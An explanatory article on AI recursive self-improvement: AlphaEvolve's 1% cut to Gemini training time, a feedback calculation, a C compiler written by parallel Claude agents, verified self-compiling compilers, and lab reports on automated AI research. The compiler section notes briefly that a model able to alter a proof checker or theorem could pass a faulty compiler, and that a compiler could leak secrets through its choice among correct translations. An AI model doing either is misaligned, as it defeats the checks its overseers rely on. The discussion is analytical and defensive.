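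Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured agents that revised their own solutions to 55 SWE-bench problems. The gain per round fell towards zero, but the remaining problems were also the hardest. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next, as it did in 9,395 sessions from before such tools existed. Levelling off is therefore not evidence that the agent itself has reached a limit. They propose keeping the model fixed, adding one ability at a time to the scaffold, and measuring both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can ever solve, but they haven't run this experiment.

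### A 1% gain that reaches the model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, can affect the training of the models it uses. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best correct programs go into a database that the next round draws from.

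AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose code, and one of its targets was the code that multiplies large matrices when Google trains Gemini. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Training time fell by much less because this code accounts for only about 5% of it.

Suppose that a 1% gain in training makes the next search 1% more productive, so k = 0.01. All rounds together then multiply the original speed by

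1/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.0101,

or about 1.01%, almost all of it from the first round. If the first round shortens a 100-day training run by a day, all the later ones together save about another quarter of an hour.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, and k is a guess. Like a compiler's optimization, the faster code lets the same training run finish sooner but doesn't make the resulting model better at searching. k could be close to zero if Google only releases the model a day earlier, though the next model might be slightly better if Google uses the saved time for more training. A second search of the same code would also probably find less than the first.

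The 1% saving, however, comes from improving a single piece of code. AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, and engineers can point it at many other programs. More importantly, a new Gemini model differs from the old one in its training data, design and size, and any of these may improve the search far more than a 1% saving in time. The formula with k = 0.01 covers only the feedback through this one piece of code and leaves out anything else the model contributes to its successor.

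### Language models as compiler writers

A language model can also write the new source code that a compiler needs for each further gain. The model's contribution to LLVM's inlining rules was small, but in early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a whole C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the work took about two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

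Even with every optimization switched on, the C compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimizations off. The agents wrote it in Rust, so it can't compile itself. If somebody rewrote it in C, a copy compiled by itself would probably run slower than one compiled by GCC, because GCC generates more efficient machine code.

The project also had problems that a fixed point doesn't explain. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked, and Carlini thought the compiler was near the limit of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could manage. Stronger models have appeared since, so this limit may have moved. But a better compiler wouldn't improve Claude unless Anthropic used it to build the software that trains or runs the model.

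Machine-checked proofs could make it safer to let programs change compilers. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, an essay on AI safety, proposes building a compiler that compiles itself, searches many possible translations in parallel and is proved correct. CakeML already compiles itself and has a correctness proof, but it does little searching. As in the fixed-point proof, a correct compiler that translates its own source produces another correct compiler, so the guarantee would hold for any number of rounds of self-compilation.

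The essay expresses the hope that such a compiler would "do a better job each time", but the proof doesn't provide that improvement. Only the search could bring gains after b2, as with any optimizer that runs until its time limit.

A correct compiler can also do harm, because many different binaries satisfy the usual correctness theorem, ⟦C(p)⟧ = ⟦p⟧, and the compiler chooses among them. The essay describes a hypothetical compiler that serves many customers and reveals one customer's secret source code to another through its choice between equally correct translations. The time it takes to compile could also leak information. The essay suggests that people define a set of deterministic behaviours that are all safe, and let the compiler choose one and keep to it.

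The round-by-round argument covers a compiler that translates its existing source. If a language model rewrites that source, the old theorem doesn't cover the new version, which needs its own proof of correctness. The model could also write this proof, since a proof checker can reject a false proof no matter who or what wrote it. But the model must not be able to change the checker or the theorem's statement, or it could make a faulty compiler pass.

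### Training the next model

When a loop includes training the next model, the skill at making improvements can change too, so neither the compiler's fixed task nor a frozen model's ceiling limits the loop. The laboratories' reports from late 2026 differ on how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated in September, partly from its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure shares of the work, while k depends on how much sooner or better the next model arrives as a result. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly,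 although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The research group Epoch AI tested a harder part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.
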